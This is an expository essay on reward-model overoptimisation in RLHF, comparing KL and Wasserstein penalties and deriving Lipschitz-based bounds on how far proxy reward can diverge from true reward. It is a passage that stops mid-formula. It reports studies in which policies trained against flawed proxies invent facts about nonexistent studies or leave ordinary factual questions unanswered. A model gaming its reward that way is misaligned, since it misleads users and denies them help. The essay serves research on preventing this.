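# Lipschitz assumptions behind Wasserstein bounds on proxy-reward overoptimisation

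## Proxy rewards, overoptimisation and distance between policies

Developers can train a language model to score well with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. These predictions are imperfect, so training that pushes the score up far enough can make the responses worse, a failure called reward-model overoptimisation. Developers usually guard against this by keeping the trained model close to the model they started from, and how much protection that gives depends on how they measure closeness. One proposal uses the Wasserstein distance, because a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality then turns a small distance into a limit on the damage. The limit is only useful if the reward model's errors are Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit on how quickly they change from one response to a similar one. Researchers disagree on whether the errors of real reward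 models change gradually enough.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. In this last step, the language model is called the *policy*, π, and it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The policy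 at the start of the step is the *reference policy*, π0.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number, r(x, y). The usual way to fit it assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is

σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred about 88% of the time. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the collected pairs. The preference probabilities and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither.

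The number r is the *proxy reward*. It is meant to measure the *true reward*, r*, which is what developers want. The difference e = r − r* is the *reward error*. Some of it arises because the model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, some because the comparisons are finite in number, and some because paid labellers in a controlled setting want slightly different things from later users. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) stresses that training also changes which responses the policy writes. The reward model must then score text unlike the text it was fitted on, so good accuracy at the start is weak evidence of good accuracy later.

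*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two proxy rewards, one built on the Qwen family of models and one on the Llama family, matched so that each agreed with 79.8% of held-out preferences. Neither proxy distinguished true answers from false ones. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against the Llama proxy left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Two reward models of equal accuracy can thus have very different errors, and the policy ends up giving responses whose reward the proxy overestimates.

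Not every error does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case: if r = r* + c for some constant c, the numbers are all wrong but the ranking is right, and selecting by r is as good as selecting by r*. Harm comes from the way the error varies between the responses that training makes rarer and those that it makes more common. Write E_π[·] for an average over responses drawn from π. Since r* = r − e,

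change in true reward = change in proxy reward − (E_π[e] − E_π0[e]).

The bracketed term is the increase in average reward error, so any constant error cancels. True reward rises if this increase is smaller than the gain in proxy reward, and falls if it is larger, even though proxy reward has gone up.

### The pattern of overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million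 to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against these proxies with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself.

Under both methods the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence (defined below) between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold reward followed D(α − βD) for best-of-n and D(α − β log D) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at D = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at D = α/β. Gao and his co-authors chose the form of this curve from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more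 data, gave better gold scores.

The fall in gold reward matters more than its gap from the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward were normally distributed and the proxy added independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy reward would still raise the gold reward, only more slowly. Instead, the gold reward eventually fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or the error was related to the responses themselves. The second explanation fits what Wang, Du and colleagues later saw.

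In 2026, Wang, Liu and Blanchet found the same pattern when they trained a half-billion-parameter policy against a proxy that agreed with a separate, held-out reward model on 85.7% of pairs. With PPO, the gain in held-out reward peaked at 1.20, when the proxy gain was 2.35. With GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, the peak was 1.27, against a proxy gain of 2.80. If the two scores share a unit, the average reward error had risen by 1.15 with PPO and 1.53 with GRPO, about half of the proxy gain in each case. The pattern also appears when the proxy scores answers against written lists of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score continued to rise to 72%.

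Wang, Liu and Blanchet did not penalise distance from the reference policy in their training objective. Wang, Du and colleagues did, and their gold reward levelled off, whereas it fell in the other experiments. They credit the penalty for this plateau. Even so, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no counterpart in gold reward. Gold reward fell by at most 0.007 standard deviations with tighter penalties and by 0.067 in an exploratory run with a looser one.

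### The KL penalty and what it leaves out

The penalty in question subtracts from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a fixed prompt, training maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0), where KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π0(y)).

The sum runs over all responses, and β (not the β in the curves above) sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become. It is zero when the policies agree, and very large when the new policy often writes things that the reference policy almost never would. Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularisation, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Some training for reasoning tasks omits it, including DAPO, the recipe that *ARMOR* (2026) takes as its unpenalised baseline. In that paper,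 validation performance got worse as soon as training continued past the point where overoptimisation sets in, while a very heavy penalty stopped the policy from improving at all.

The case for KL is partly one of convenience, since both models already compute the probabilities it needs. It also has a clean solution. If the policy could take any form, the best one under this objective would be

π(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

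with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If that extra point is pure reward error, the factor is the same.

It is less clear how well KL tracks overoptimisation. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold reward at a given KL distance was the same with or without it. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for a comparable gain, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods. They note that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great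 deal while barely increasing KL.

Part of the trouble is that each term in the formula compares π(y) with π0(y) for the same response y, and no term relates y to any other response. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, illustrate this with single tokens, the words or word fragments from which a language model builds text. A model sees a picture of a small cat and must name it, choosing from cat, kitten, dog and table. The reference policy puts most of its probability on "cat". One new policy prefers "kitten", and another prefers "table". Intuitively, the first has hardly moved from the reference. But KL is infinite for both, because each new policy uses a word that the reference gives no probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL that stays finite, also gives both policies the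 same value. Neither measure would change if the labels on the four words were shuffled.

### Distance between responses, distance between policies

To do better, we have to specify which responses are alike. A *ground metric* d does this by assigning a distance d(y, y′) to every pair of responses. The distance is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, it is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the total distance through a third response. One example is the minimum number of words that must be changed to turn one text into another. Another is the distance between a neural network's vector representations of the texts, as long as different texts get different vectors. In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) stress that choosing the ground metric is a modelling decision, not just a numerical detail,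 because it determines what counts as a good match.

The *Wasserstein distance* W1 extends the ground metric from single responses to whole policies. Picture the reference policy as a pile of sand spread over the responses, with the height at each response equal to its probability, and suppose that someone must reshape it into the new policy. Moving an amount of sand costs that amount times the distance it travels. A transport plan γ specifies how much probability γ(y, y′) goes from y to y′; the amounts leaving y must add up to π0(y), and the amounts arriving at y′ to π(y′). Then

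W1(π, π0) = min over all such plans γ of Σ γ(y, y′) d(y, y′).

If the reference policy always produces one response and the new policy always produces another, W1 is the distance between the two responses. That distance is smaller between "cat" and "kitten" than between "cat" and "table".

*Total variation distance* measures the share of probability on which two policies disagree:

TV(π, π0) = ½ Σ |π(y) − π0(y)|.

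Total variation distance equals W1 under a ground metric that puts any two different responses at distance 1. Like KL, it does not depend on how similar the responses are.

A small example shows the three measures side by side. Suppose that only three responses are possible, A, B and C, and that they lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3. The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the new policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A has lost 0.3, C has gained 0.3, and B is unchanged. Carrying 0.3 of the probability from A to C, a distance of 3, costs

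W1 = 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

No transport plan has a smaller total of probability mass times distance moved. On a line, W1 equals the area between the two cumulative probability curves, a standard identity that *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) sets out. The curves are at 0.5 and 0.2 between positions 0 and 1, and at 0.8 and 0.5 between 1 and 3, so the area is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9. Total variation is 0.3, and the KL divergence is about 0.27. If B and C swap positions, so that C is at 1 and B is at 3, total variation and KL don't change, but W1 drops to 0.3.

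*Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) also gives two examples in which one of W1 and total variation tends to zero while the other does not. In the first, one distribution puts probability 1/n at the point n on a line and the rest at 0, and the other puts everything at 0. As n grows, total variation tends to zero, but W1 stays at 1 because probability 1/n has to move a distance n. The second example compares the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 with the density 1 + sin(2πnx). As n grows, total variation stays at about 0.32, but W1 is 1/(2πn) and tends to zero because probability moves only between neighbouring peaks and troughs of the density.

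What remains is a way to say how fast the reward error changes along these distances. The *Lipschitz constant* L of the error is the steepest slope between any two responses:

L = max over all pairs y ≠ y′ of |e(y) − e(y′)| / d(y, y′).

A single pair of responses can make the Lipschitz constant L large. If two responses lie 0.1 apart and their errors differ by 2, then L is at least 20, however slowly the error changes elsewhere. When responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so L is always finite and what matters is its size.

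In the ripple example, nearly a third of the probability moves to different points, but W1 can be made arbitrarily small. A policy could similarly shift much of its probability onto responses that are close to the old ones under d. The reward error might hardly change between these neighbours, or it might change a great deal, so a small W1 does not guarantee little damage without a further assumption about how the reward error varies with d.

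## The bound and why it needs Lipschitz error

The missing assumption, that the reward error is Lipschitz, comes from a second way of computing W1. W1 is defined as a minimum over ways of moving probability, but a theorem from the 1950s shows that it also equals a maximum over functions that change slowly enough. Any such function therefore obeys a bound, including the reward error if it meets this condition.

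### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

Fix a prompt, and let f be a function that gives every response a number. Suppose that f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that |f(y) − f(y′)| ≤ d(y, y′) for every pair of responses. The theorem is

W1(π, π0) = max over all such f of (E_π[f] − E_π0[f]).

If W1 is small, the two policies have nearly the same average for every function that changes no faster than distance does.

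The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published the transport problem and a dual problem in a short note in 1942. In *Kantorovich metric*, Vershik credits the version with Lipschitz functions to a later paper by Kantorovich and his pupil G. Sh. Rubinshtein, who told Vershik about the work in 1956–57. Kantorovich interpreted the functions in his dual problems as prices. In his memoir *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* (2007), Vershik recalls that Kantorovich called them "objectively determined valuations" because the word "price" would have invited ideological attack.

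Reading f as a price makes half of the theorem almost obvious. Suppose sand costs f(y) per unit at site y, and carrying a unit from y to y′ costs d(y, y′). A trader buys the old pile, carries it into the shape of the new one and sells it there. If the prices at any two sites differ by no more than the cost of carrying a unit between them, the trader cannot profit on any unit, so the piles differ in value by at most the total carrying cost. This holds however the sand is moved, including the cheapest way, for which the total carrying cost is W1.

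The same argument in symbols is elementary. Take any transport plan γ from π0 to π. The amounts leaving y add up to π0(y) and the amounts arriving at y′ add up to π(y′), so

E_π[f] − E_π0[f] = Σ γ(y, y′) (f(y′) − f(y)) ≤ Σ γ(y, y′) d(y, y′).

The left side does not depend on the plan. Choosing the cheapest plan on the right gives E_π[f] − E_π0[f] ≤ W1(π, π0).

The harder half is showing that some f reaches equality. For a finite set of responses, the duality theorem of linear programming gives two functions u and v with u(y) + v(y′) ≤ d(y, y′) for all y and y′, and with E_π0[u] + E_π[v] equal to W1. The survey by Zhu and colleagues covers this two-function form for general transport costs. When the cost is a metric, one function is enough. Let f(y′) be the smallest value of d(y, y′) − u(y) over all y. By the triangle inequality, f changes no faster than distance, and the constraint on u and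 v gives f ≥ v and −f ≥ u. So E_π[f] − E_π0[f] is at least W1, and by the easy half it is at most W1.

In the three-response example, A, B and C lie at positions 0, 1 and 3, and the policy changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If f is the position, its average rises from 0.9 to 1.8. The plan moves 0.3 of the probability from A to C, a distance of 3, and 0.3 × 3 is also 0.9. Because this equals the rise in the average, both the function and the plan are optimal. Vershik gives the general criterion that a plan is optimal exactly when some function with Lipschitz constant 1 changes by the full distance along every route the plan uses.

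### The bound on the gap

Now let e be the reward error, with Lipschitz constant L > 0. The function e/L has Lipschitz constant 1, and so does −e/L. Applying the easy half of duality to both gives

|E_π[e] − E_π0[e]| ≤ L · W1(π, π0).

The change in true reward equals the change in proxy reward minus the increase in average error, so

true gain ≥ proxy gain − L · W1(π, π0).

The derivation is elementary, and other fields use the same inequality. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) presents it as a standard result and proves it by the same rescaling, to bound how far an average can fall when the real distribution lies within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed one.

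If the three responses have proxy rewards r = (1, 1.6, 3) and errors e = (0, 0.2, 0.5), their true rewards are (1, 1.4, 2.5). The slopes between pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Distance | Slope of the error e | Slope of the proxy r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Lip(·) denotes the Lipschitz constant of a function. The steepest entries in the table give Lip(e) = 0.2 and Lip(r) = 0.7. Moving 0.3 of the probability from A to C raises the average proxy reward by 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 and the average error by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the true gain is 0.45. The proxy gain, the Wasserstein distance of 0.9 and Lip(e) = 0.2 are enough to guarantee a true gain of at least 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.

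The guarantee falls 0.03 short because the error climbs more slowly from A to C than from A to B. If the error at C were 0.6, the Lipschitz constant would still be 0.2, but the average error would rise by 0.18 and the guarantee would be exact. The harder half of duality shows that such an error exists for any two policies. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in another setting, where the largest difference in averages that any function with Lipschitz constant L can produce is L times W1. Improving the bound therefore requires knowing more about the error than its Lipschitz constant.

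### A bound on change, not on level

The inequality limits how much the average error changes when the policy changes, but not how large that error is. For example, a constant error has a Lipschitz constant of zero, however large it is.

To bound the level, one must also know the error at the starting point:

|E_π[e]| ≤ |E_π0[e]| + L · W1(π, π0).

*Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025), which concerns systems that bid for online advertising, has a bound of this kind. The gap between a planner's score from a learned evaluator and its true performance is at most the evaluator's largest bias on its training data plus a Lipschitz constant times Wasserstein distances. This gap is the right quantity for predicting how well a system will do. To decide whether training has improved a policy, it is enough to know how the gap changes, which doesn't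 require measuring the initial bias.

Real training uses many prompts, and the error e(x, y) depends on the prompt x as well as the response y. The policy chooses only the response. We can therefore apply the bound to each prompt separately and average:

average true gain ≥ average proxy gain − E_x[L(x) · W1(π(· | x), π0(· | x))],

where L(x) is the Lipschitz constant of the error among responses to x alone. A reward model might overrate every answer to legal questions by 2 points and underrate every answer to cooking questions by 1. Neither mistake does any harm, because each is constant among the responses that compete with one another. This is fortunate, since people compare responses to the same prompt, and their choices cannot determine these constants. The bound does not need them.

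The distance must keep prompts separate. Na and colleagues define their general penalty this way, as a distance between the two policies' responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. A single Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of prompt–response pairs is never larger, because a transport plan can also move probability from one prompt to another. But a bound using that distance would also require the error to change slowly between similar prompts, and the constants would no longer cancel.

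### Why no weaker condition will do

The Lipschitz condition is sufficient for the proof. An elementary argument shows that it is also necessary if the bound must hold for every pair of policies.

Suppose that |E_π[e] − E_π0[e]| ≤ K · W1(π, π0) for some constant K and all policies π and π0. Pick any two responses y and y′. Let the reference policy always write y and the new policy always write y′. The two average errors are e(y) and e(y′), and W1 is d(y, y′), so the assumed bound becomes

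|e(y′) − e(y)| ≤ K · d(y, y′).

Since the two responses were arbitrary, e is Lipschitz with a constant of at most K. A bound of this form therefore holds if and only if the error is Lipschitz, and the smallest valid constant is the same for both.

Many distances between distributions are the largest difference in averages over some class of functions. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) calls the largest class that produces a given distance its maximal generator. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) lists W1 as the distance produced by functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, and the argument above shows that this class is W1's maximal generator. For total variation, the maximal generator is the class of functions whose values differ by at most 1, however abruptly they change.

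Bounds for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment also need a Lipschitz assumption. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026) bounds the error in a plan's predicted value by the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real next states, provided that the predicted value is Lipschitz in the state. The paper calls this assumption "indispensable", because without it a predicted state can be close to the real one and still have a very different value.

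The bound needs almost the same condition on e even when the reference policy is fixed and its responses vary, as in actual training. Suppose we move a small probability ε from any response y that the reference policy sometimes writes to another response y′. The average error changes by ε(e(y′) − e(y)). The distance between the two policies is ε · d(y, y′), since moving that probability directly from y to y′ achieves this distance and the function f(z) = d(y, z) shows that no plan does better. The ε cancels, leaving the same condition on e for this pair. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability, so the condition covers every pair. It limits the damage *per unit of distance*, though the damage itself may be tiny if ε is tiny.

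Two other restrictions can weaken the requirement. The first is to exclude some responses. If all the policies being considered produce only responses from a set S, only the slopes of the error between members of S matter. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) quotes the lemma that makes this precise, which states that a function defined on a finite subset of a metric space extends to the whole space with the same Lipschitz constant. The error can vary arbitrarily outside S, because replacing it there with the Lipschitz extension would not change its average for any permitted policy.

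The second is to restrict how probability moves. Let γ be the cheapest plan between two particular policies. Dividing the change in average error by W1 gives, by elementary algebra,

(E_π[e] − E_π0[e]) / W1(π, π0) = weighted average of (e(y′) − e(y)) / d(y, y′),

where the weight on each pair is γ(y, y′) d(y, y′) / W1(π, π0). Only the routes that the plan uses count. In the example, the policy moves from A to C, and a constant of 0.17 would be enough for that move, even though L is 0.2. If training produced only policies that use gentle slopes, a bound with a constant much smaller than L would hold for all of them. The necessity argument leaves this possibility open, but somebody would have to show that training stays within such a set. Training pushes probability towards high proxy reward, and a steep rise in the error is one way for the proxy reward to be high.

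### What a finite constant is worth

For responses of limited length, the constant L is not only finite but has a simple ceiling:

L ≤ (range of the error) / (smallest distance between two different responses).

If an embedding gives two different texts the same vector, the distance between embeddings is not a metric on texts, and if the errors on those texts differ, no finite Lipschitz constant L exists. Otherwise, the useful question is how L compares with the other quantities in the bound.

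The average error cannot rise by more than the range of the error, whatever the policy does, so the Wasserstein bound is informative only if L · W1 is smaller than that range. Suppose that d counts changed words, that changing one particular word alters the error by 1 point, and that the range of the error is 10. Then L is at least 1. If the optimal transport plan from the old policy to the new one changes 60 words per response on average, the bound is at least 60 points, but the average error cannot rise by more than 10.

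L means little on its own because it depends on the unit of distance. Doubling every distance halves L and doubles W1, leaving their product unchanged. An L of 20 may therefore be harmless under one metric and far too large under another. A better test compares the error with the proxy reward under the same metric, and turning the bound into a training penalty produces this comparison.

### The useful window for a penalty

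Instead of computing the bound after training, developers can build it into the objective and maximise

E_π[r] − β · W1(π, π0).

The *penalised gain* is the proxy gain minus β · W1, and it is zero for the reference policy. Na and colleagues train language models on an objective of this type, but they use a smoothed version of the distance, computed token by token.

Two elementary observations fix the useful values of β. If β ≥ Lip(e), the gap bound gives

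true gain ≥ proxy gain − Lip(e) · W1 ≥ penalised gain.

Every policy with a positive penalised gain is then a real improvement on the reference policy, even if training does not find the best policy.

Applying the same inequality to r instead of e shows that the proxy gain is at most Lip(r) · W1. If β ≥ Lip(r), the penalty is at least as large as any gain, so no policy has a positive penalised gain and the reference policy is already optimal. Reinforcement learning researchers have used this inequality for the reward for some time. In *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024) credit Pirotta and co-authors (2015) with a version for tasks with many steps, which limits the difference between two policies' returns to the Lipschitz constant of the reward times the Wasserstein distance between the situations and actions that the policies visit.

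A penalty that both certifies improvement and permits some must therefore satisfy

Lip(e) ≤ β < Lip(r).

Such a β exists only if Lip(e) < Lip(r). The error must therefore be smoother than the proxy reward, and a bound on Lip(e) alone is not enough.

The best policy under this objective moves all the probability at each response y to whichever response y′ maximises r(y′) − β · d(y, y′). Choosing a new policy together with a transport plan amounts to deciding where to send the probability at each y. Each unit sent to y′ adds r(y′) to the objective and subtracts β · d(y, y′). *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) proves this for reinforcement learning in general, with distances between actions. Under a KL penalty, the best policy instead multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on that response's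 reward.

In the example, the window runs from 0.2 up to, but not including, 0.7. With β = 0.3, leaving probability at A gives a value of 1, moving it to B gives 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, and moving it to C gives 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. Moving probability from B to C gives 2.4, compared with 1.6 for leaving it at B. The best policy therefore always writes C. Its proxy gain is 1.42 and its distance from the reference policy is 2.1, so its penalised gain is 1.42 − 0.63 = 0.79. Its true gain is higher, at 1.08. The less extreme policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has a penalised gain of 0.33 and a true gain of 0.45.

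At β = 0.7, that policy has a penalised gain of 0.60 − 0.63 = −0.03. Probability at A now contributes most if it stays there, and probability at B contributes 1.6 whether it stays or moves to C, so no change beats the reference policy. The best policy changes abruptly as β rises. For any β below 2/3 it always writes C, and from 0.7 upwards the reference policy is optimal. A penalty inside the window certifies that the policy has improved, but does not necessarily keep it close to the reference policy.

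A developer who wants closeness can set a limit instead, and maximise the proxy reward subject to W1(π, π0) ≤ δ. A duality theorem for such limits, which *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) states in a general form, connects the two versions:

best average proxy reward = min over β ≥ 0 of {βδ + E_π0[max over y′ of (r(y′) − β · d(y, y′))]}.

Song and colleagues derive the same formula for policies and show that the best β never exceeds the steepest slope of the function they maximise. With δ = 0.9 in the example, the minimum is at β = 2/3 and the best policy is (0.4, 0, 0.6). This policy moves all the probability at B, where the proxy reward rises fastest per unit of distance, and uses the rest of the limit to move probability from A. Its proxy gain is 0.62, its guaranteed gain 0.44 and its true gain 0.48. Using a limit does not relax the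 condition on the error, because the proxy gain is at most Lip(r) · δ and so can exceed the allowance Lip(e) · δ only if Lip(e) is smaller than Lip(r).

A single spike in the error can close the window. Suppose there is a fourth response D, 0.1 beyond C, which the reference policy never produces. Its proxy reward is 4 and its true reward is 0, so its error is 4. The Lipschitz constants are now set by the slopes between C and D, which are 10 for the proxy reward and 35 for the error. With β = 0.3, all the probability moves to D, so the proxy reward rises by 2.42 while the true reward falls from 1.42 to 0. With β = 5, only the probability at C moves to D, and the true reward falls by 0.5. Every β below 10 makes the policy worse, and at 10 or above the reference policy is optimal under the penalised objective. Moving probability from A to C would still improve the policy, but no value of β produces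 that change.

The window can also close when the proxy reward r is smooth, because the bound needs the error e = r − r* to be smooth. Suppose that changing one word makes a correct answer wrong but barely changes the reward model's score. The true reward r* then changes sharply while the proxy does not, so the error also changes sharply.

Adding separate bounds on the Lipschitz constants of r and r* also cannot establish the required inequality. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, a lemma that the auto-bidding paper also uses, so Lip(e) ≤ Lip(r) + Lip(r*). This upper bound is never below Lip(r), but the window is open only if Lip(e) < Lip(r). To prove that it is open, one must show that the proxy follows the true reward closely where the proxy is steepest, so that the steep parts largely cancel in the difference.

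In some applications of duality, the Lipschitz constant can be derived from a known formula. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) protects language-model training against errors in preference data by considering every distribution of score gaps within a Wasserstein distance ε of the observed one. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form −log σ(z), where z is the score gap. The slope of this loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the average loss can rise by at most ε. The Lipschitz constant of the reward error can't be derived this way, because nobody can write down the true reward.

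In practice, developers choose β by trial. Na and colleagues searched for values at which training was stable and picked the model that performed best. On a dialogue task, models trained with their penalty beat the starting model over a broad range of β, while training with KL-like penalties was stable only in narrow ranges. This is good evidence that the method is easy to tune, but it does not show that any of those values was at least Lip(e). Testing pairs of responses could not show this either. Each pair gives a slope, and the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the steepest slope found. This lower bound is enough for the proxy reward, because one steep pair can show that β is below Lip(r). The certificate, however, needs an upper limit on the error's slope over all pairs, which a sample cannot establish, although it can show that a chosen β is too small.

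## The view that reward error is smooth between similar responses

A developer who wants the certificate therefore has to assume an upper limit on the slope of the reward error. The argument for this assumption starts with paraphrases. A person would find "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." equally good, and there is little reason to expect a reward model to score them far apart. If neither the true reward nor the proxy changes much between the two, the error doesn't either. On this view, the error grows gradually as training moves the policy away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, so the distance moved is a fair measure of the risk.

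The pair of sentences comes from Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, who use it to argue for Wasserstein distance over KL but do not discuss the slope of the reward error. Some researchers state a Lipschitz assumption and prove theorems from it. Others penalise a Wasserstein distance because it reflects differences in meaning, or because it works. Their success is weaker evidence for the assumption than it may seem.

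### Smooth rewards in control problems

The assumption is most natural in control problems, where states and actions are physical quantities such as positions and forces. Suppose a robot's reward is minus the distance between its hand and a target. By the triangle inequality, moving the hand one centimetre changes that distance by at most one centimetre, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 and does not need to be estimated.

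Pirotta and co-authors worked with problems of this type in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes* (2015). Let a reward t steps ahead count with weight γ^t, for some γ below 1, and let μ_π be the share of this weighted time that policy π spends in each combination of state and action. The policy's return is its average reward under μ_π divided by 1 − γ, so the easy half of duality gives

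|return of π − return of π′| ≤ Lip(r) / (1 − γ) · W1(μ_π, μ_π′).

The factor 1 / (1 − γ) accounts for small differences adding up over many steps, and it equals 100 when γ = 0.99. Pirotta and co-authors also assumed that the environment and the policies respond smoothly. They used the resulting bounds to choose policy updates that guarantee an improvement at every iteration.

The reward in that problem is given, so there is no reward error. Replacing the reward r with the reward error e in the same inequality bounds the damage from a learned reward, but the designer can no longer calculate the Lipschitz constant from a formula.

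### Why a smooth error is hard to hide

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, brought the assumption to learned rewards. Their measure, EPIC, gives a distance from 0 to 1 between a learned reward and the true one, without training a policy. It compares the two rewards over a chosen *coverage distribution* of states and actions, and ignores certain differences, such as a change of scale, that cannot alter which policy is best. They also bounded the *regret*, the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. With finitely many states and actions, the regret is at most a multiple of the EPIC distance. The multiple is proportional to K, the largest factor by which either of these policies makes an event more probable than it is under the coverage distribution.

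In continuous spaces, K can be infinite. Suppose the coverage distribution is uniform over a floor and the best policy follows a single line across it. The line has no area, so the learned reward can take any values there without changing the average difference between the rewards, and the regret can be arbitrarily large. For text, K can be finite but too large to be useful, as when training gives probability 0.5 to a response that had probability 10^−40 under the coverage distribution.

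Gleave and colleagues remove the problem by assuming that both rewards are Lipschitz. The error is then Lipschitz too, with some constant L, so an error on the line must extend to the floor on either side, where it affects the average. If the error has magnitude h at some response, its magnitude is at least h/2 at every response within a distance h/(2L). With L = 0.2 and h = 4, this distance is 10. If the coverage distribution puts 5% of its probability on responses within that distance, the average magnitude of the error is at least 0.1. A more careful version of the argument shows that the regret tends to zero as the EPIC distance does, provided that the space is bounded and the coverage distribution has a density above some positive minimum everywhere.

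I think the best reason to want the assumption is that, if errors are smooth, a developer can find the dangerous ones by testing ordinary responses before any policy exploits them. But this may take a very large number of responses. In a space with k dimensions, halving the radius of a neighbourhood divides its volume by 2^k, which is about 10^30 for 100 dimensions. A test set of realistic size may then contain nothing close enough to a response with a dangerous error to reveal it.

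To bound the regret itself, Gleave and colleagues define a *relaxed Wasserstein distance*, W_α. Ordinary transport has to turn the new distribution μ exactly into the coverage distribution ν. Relaxed transport may stop at any distribution that gives each point at most α times its probability under ν, where α is at least 1. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary W1. They prove that for any function f with Lipschitz constant L,

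E_μ[|f|] ≤ α · E_ν[|f|] + L · W_α(μ, ν).

The three-response example shows how the relaxation can tighten the limit on average error. Responses A, B and C lie at positions 0, 1 and 3 and have errors 0, 0.2 and 0.5, so L is 0.2. The reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) serves as the coverage distribution and has an average error of 0.16, while the new policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has an average error of 0.31. With α = 1, the inequality limits the new average to 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. With α = 1.6, only 0.18 of the probability has to move from C to B, a distance of 2. The transport term is then 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, and the limit falls to 0.256 + 0.072 = 0.328. With α = 2.5, no probability has to move, but the limit rises to 0.40. The lowest of these limits, at α = 1.6, depends on both how much more probable a response may become and how far probability may move.

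The final theorem bounds the regret by

16 ‖R‖ · (α · EPIC / (1 − γ) + L · Σ γ^t B_t),

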